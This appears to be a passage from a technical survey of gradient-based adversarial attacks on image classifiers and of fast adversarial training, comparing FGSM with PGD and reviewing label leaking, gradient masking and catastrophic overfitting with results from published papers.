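Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard iterative attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Its update is the same, but they described the clipping as a projection onto the set of allowed images. The main practical difference is that they started from a random point within the budget and often repeated the attack from several such points. They treated both FGSM and PGD as attempts to find the change within the budget that gives the highest loss.

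Mądry and colleagues examined how well PGD finds the allowed change that most increases the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. Some of the harmful changes pointed against the gradient at the clean image, and the agreement with that gradient weakened as the changes grew. FGSM cannot find changes that point against this gradient, because it always moves with it. For small ε, though, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

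### How much a single step misses

Mądry and colleagues measured the gap on two networks that they had trained on PGD examples to resist attack. The gradient counts follow from the number of steps and starting points:

| Dataset and ε | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1) | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
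| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 100 steps from 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 of the pixel range | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and the strongest PGD attack lowered it by 9.5, so the single step caused only about a third of the drop that PGD did. On CIFAR-10, it caused about three quarters.

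Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. An attack tries only some of those changes, so accuracy under FGSM is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is more likely to be far below that limit if the network was trained on FGSM examples, for two reasons. The attack can leave a trace of the true label that the network learns to use (label leaking), and the gradient can stop pointing to harmful changes (gradient masking).

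An earlier result shows how far off the upper limit can be. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported in 2015 that a network kept 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, but they tested it only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues objected that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right on at most 10% of them.

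### Where one step did better

The ranking can change when the attacker has no access to the target's weights and must compute the change on another model. Kurakin and colleagues tested such transfer attacks on ImageNet at an ε of 16/255, using two Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for repeated steps towards the least likely label. The order of success was reversed on the first network. They suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks may overfit to the weights of the network used to compute them.

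Part of FGSM's advantage comes from how transfer was counted. The 56% is a share of only the images that fooled the first network, and FGSM produced fewer of those. Kurakin and colleagues also altered 1,000 random images and counted every error, including on images the second network would have misclassified anyway. That network was wrong on 52% of the FGSM images, 51% of the basic iterative ones and 32% of the others. In all twelve pairings of four Inception networks, FGSM still caused more errors than the basic iterative method, by one to ten percentage points.

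The advantage does not always hold. In the Taiwanese homework, an iterative attack is expected to transfer much better than FGSM, although students may use different substitute models for the two attacks. Mądry and colleagues found little difference between FGSM and seven-step PGD on their CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 67.0% on FGSM examples and 64.2% on PGD examples when both were made with a second network trained in the same way. When the examples were made with a normally trained network, its accuracy was 85.6% for FGSM and 86.0% for PGD.

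FGSM changes also survived a camera better. In their study of the physical world, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photographs automatically. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of attack and ε. At an ε of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, Inception v3 gave these results:

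| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Successful examples undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly once photographed. FGSM was the weakest attack on the original image files but the strongest after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to iterative attacks relying on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. FGSM examples also survived best overall in their tests with artificial distortions, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

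FGSM examples survived being printed and photographed better than iterative ones, even when Kurakin and colleagues kept only examples that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. Photography undid 5.1% of the FGSM examples, but 60.0% and 87.5% of those from the two iterative methods. The samples are small, however, and FGSM's robustness depended on a large change to the image. At an ε of 2, photography undid 61.1% of its successes on randomly chosen images.

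### Present use and evaluation practice

Recent papers mostly run FGSM beside a stronger attack. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small robot car that sends its camera images to a server, where the detector YOLOv8 looks for signs, traffic lights and vehicles. They assumed an attacker inside the server who alters each image before detection. The table shows precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds:

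| Attack at ε = 0.04 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The detector still finds nearly half of the objects under FGSM but only about one in seven under a ten-step attack, so the FGSM result alone understates how much an attack can reduce detection. The paper equates 0.04 with 8/255, but on a 0-to-1 scale it is slightly more than 10/255. The experiment does not show how the altered images would affect the car's driving, because the reported track trials varied only network delay and packet loss.

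When speed matters most, computing even one gradient can take too long. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek and colleagues (2026) predicted the gradient instead and produced 532% more successful attacks per unit of time on language models, though with a lower success rate per attempt.

The usual minimum test for a defence is now much stronger than FGSM. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PGD and APGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, as almost universal benchmarks. Researchers also use AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks, and count an image as robust only if none of them succeeds.

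Researchers combine attacks because running one attack for more steps does not fix all its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues ran PGD for 500 steps on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist it, with an ε of 8/255. A method based on Carlini and Wagner's attack, also run for 500 steps, fooled the network on an additional 1.57% of the test images, while PGD succeeded on 1.84% that the other method missed.

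Liu and colleagues trace some of PGD's failures to the goal it shares with FGSM, which is to raise the loss. The loss depends only on the correct label's probability. In one of their examples, PGD reduced that probability to 30%, but no other label exceeded 20%, so the classifier was still right. Another change left the correct label at 35% but raised a wrong one to 57%, which fooled the classifier even though the loss was lower. This is compatible with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which was about how high a loss an attack can reach, not how many images it can fool.

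Such failures can distort comparisons between defences. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues compared ordinary PGD training with a variant called MART. PGD fooled the ordinary network on 56.6% of images and the MART network on 48.5%, an apparent improvement of eight percentage points. The Carlini and Wagner attack fooled them on 56.3% and 53.7%, which reduced the improvement to less than three points.

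## Does training on its examples make a network robust?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples by replacing the ordinary loss with an equal mix of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

0.5·J(θ, x, y) + 0.5·J(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

In this procedure, called adversarial training, the gradient g comes from the network's current weights, so every training step produces new adversarial examples.

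For logistic regression, where FGSM finds the worst change exactly, the attack moves the score away from the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This shift was 3.92 in the example of threes and sevens. The second term therefore trains the classifier to be right by more than that amount. The classifier can achieve this by shrinking its weights, as it would under L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Unlike with weight decay, the pressure to shrink the weights fades once the classifier is confident enough to stay correct despite the shift.

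On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units and used the error on adversarial validation digits to decide when to stop training. Over five runs, the larger network's error on clean digits averaged 0.782%. Without adversarial training its error was 1.14%, so its size alone does not explain the improvement.

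The error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection. Networks trained on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and with noise drawn evenly from −ε to ε, the error was 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a difficult example.

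### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet in 2016. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with adversarial versions. They drew a separate ε for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value.

The network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and attacking the images using FGSM with an ε of 8/255 raised its accuracy to 88.7%.

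Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM using the true label to compute its change in a single step, which makes the change predictable enough for a network to learn to recognise. They call this label leaking. The linear classifier of threes and sevens shows how it could happen. FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every three and the exact opposite pattern to every seven, so a more flexible network could identify the label from the pattern and ignore the digit. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but it can still contain some information about the label.

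The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found that it leaked labels too, at most 79 out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

They advised against measuring robustness with FGSM based on the true label. Training with the network's own predicted label instead barely helped. After 90,000 steps, accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training. Training worked much better with examples made by a single step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. It raised accuracy on such examples from 27.2% to 74.5% at 8/255, close to the 77.6% on clean images.

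However, the network's accuracy was only 3.0% against the iterative form of the same attack, barely more than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images also fell slightly, although on MNIST clean accuracy had risen. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but can hurt a network that already underfits a large dataset.

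### Gradient masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) offered an explanation for why the network resisted one large step but not several small ones. They pointed out that single-step training can succeed in two ways. The network can become correct on every image within the budget, as intended, or its loss can become so curved near each training image that the gradient there no longer points to the harmful changes. In the second case, called gradient masking, the training attack fails even though those changes still exist.

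Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. Lowering the pixel reduces the loss slightly for the first 0.02, then increases it steeply. Raising it increases the loss for the first 0.02, then reduces it. The gradient at the clean image is positive, so FGSM raises the pixel by 0.3 and ends at a harmless point. An attacker who first lowered the pixel by 0.1 would find a negative gradient there and lower the pixel further, towards the harmful change.

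Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack. They raised or lowered each pixel at random by half the budget, computed the gradient at the resulting image, and used the other half for a sign step towards the least likely label. With an ε of 16/256 of the pixel range, adding the random step increased the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It increased an ordinary Inception v3's error only from 69.6% to 80.0%.

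The randomised attack even beat an attack with two gradient steps, which produced an error of 58.3% on the trained network. For the first half of the budget, a random direction was therefore more useful than the network's gradient. The gradient pointed the wrong way, but it had not vanished. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

Transfer attacks revealed the same problem. Single-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained network an error of 36.3%, about ten percentage points more than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker with full access to the weights should not do worse than one without it. The 2014 MNIST results showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with the adversarially trained maxout network misclassifying 19.6% of examples computed on the original network but only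 17.9% of its own.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, which also trains the network on examples computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing the shape of its own loss function. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, this method reduced the highest error from any of their transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. It did not protect the network against white-box iterative attacks.

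### Random starts and cheap robustness

PGD training avoids much of this problem, but it needs several gradients to make each example. Tramèr and colleagues tried training a network on MNIST with examples from their randomised attack, which uses a random start and only one gradient. The network reached more than 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, succeeded with a different random start. They began each attack at a point drawn evenly from the whole budget, took one sign step of size α, and clipped the change back to the budget. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at an ε of 8/255, using 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

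| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

All five runs used a varying learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic to save time. The tuned single-step method came within five percentage points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time.

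Because earlier FGSM training had produced false robustness, Wong and colleagues also used formal verification, which proves that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. This was practical only for small MNIST networks and an ε of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Verified accuracy was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so single-step training can produce real robustness, at least on an easy problem.

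### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that the two runs that ended at 0% had worked at first. With plain FGSM training, the network became partly robust and then suddenly lost that robustness. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the first of those runs before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was then only 71.14%.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a network that suddenly lost its robustness during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training images, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the network had become much more robust.

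They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The linear approximation that FGSM relies on had been good for most of the training and then stopped being accurate.

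A very small network can collapse in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each of which responds to a small pattern anywhere in the image. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deeper networks.

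Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped because it exposed the network to more varied changes, including ones smaller than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change in ten-step PGD training to be exactly plus or minus ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, which matched ordinary PGD training to within the variation between runs, so the smaller changes were not necessary.

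Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average change smaller, and linear approximations are more accurate over shorter distances. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, both in units of 1/255, a pixel that starts at −5 ends at +5, whereas one that starts at +5 would reach +15 and is clipped to +8. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

which comes to about 7.1/255 in this case. With a step of 16/255, every pixel reaches the edge of the budget wherever it starts, so the random start no longer shortens the change. This fits the 0% in the table.

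If the length of the step is what matters, a shorter step without randomness should also work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping, and it kept 45.35% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was 45.60% with the random-start method and 36.35% with plain FGSM and a step of 8/255.

With a random start, the collapse still happens, but only at larger budgets. Using the recommended step of 1.25ε, training worked up to an ε of 9/255 on CIFAR-10, but at 10/255 robust accuracy fell to 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, an extra loss term that keeps gradient alignment high. It prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests at budgets up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

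### Explanations and remedies since then

Gradient alignment describes the collapse well but does not show what the network has learned. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) found that after the collapse, the adversarial changes contain information from the network itself that helps it recognise the image. This effect resembles label leaking.

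*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a weak backdoor, a learned link between a hidden pattern and a label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping a running average of the FGSM pattern for each class and penalising new patterns for resembling it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, random-start training ended with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD without the penalty and 21.0% with it. The result supports the idea that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, although a penalty on the attack's direction could also help by changing the shape of the loss.

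Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair networks that had already collapsed. One epoch of training on clean images could restore stable training, but collapse tended to recur. They observed that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights. Penalising these was a more lasting remedy and kept all three of their CIFAR-10 runs stable.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse partly to training with one fixed step size. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had become resistant at particular distances from the image, much as Kurakin and colleagues' networks had when trained at one ε. SORA therefore varies the step size for each pixel and reduces the maximum step when the loss becomes more curved.

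To detect that curvature, SORA compares the gradient used to make an adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example, which training computes anyway. In one CIFAR-10 run, a related measure began to fall about 50 weight updates before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

SORA's advantage was largest on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, at an ε of 8/255. It kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which uses larger random starts, kept 1.90%. Both methods used settings fixed in advance. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing significantly worse on other datasets. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents collapse in general.

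In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that most of the fall took only 75 batches. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% instead, so even an iterative attack can be too weak to reveal a collapse.

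Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

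This fits poorly with the backdoor account, because a network that learned to read a pattern should become much better at the training task. Pan's training used label smoothing, which rewards less than full confidence in the correct label. With ten classes and the usual form of smoothing at Pan's setting of 0.4, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. Even a large gain in accuracy would then lower the loss by only a modest percentage, which may explain part of the disagreement.

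Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. This does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan also combined the resets with a stronger single-step method that keeps the network's outputs similar on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in two of four runs without the resets and in none of four with them. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

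Pan compared the result with methods from Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tests more than 20 fast methods with the same networks and training settings and without extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
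| LIET, which removes label information | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM training scores above 0% here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on validation images. Averaging the weights raised PGD training's score on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points, so the last row is the fairer comparison for the newest methods. Pan's method roughly matched that row's score in about half the training time, 1.05 hours instead of two, but still misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 images under attack.
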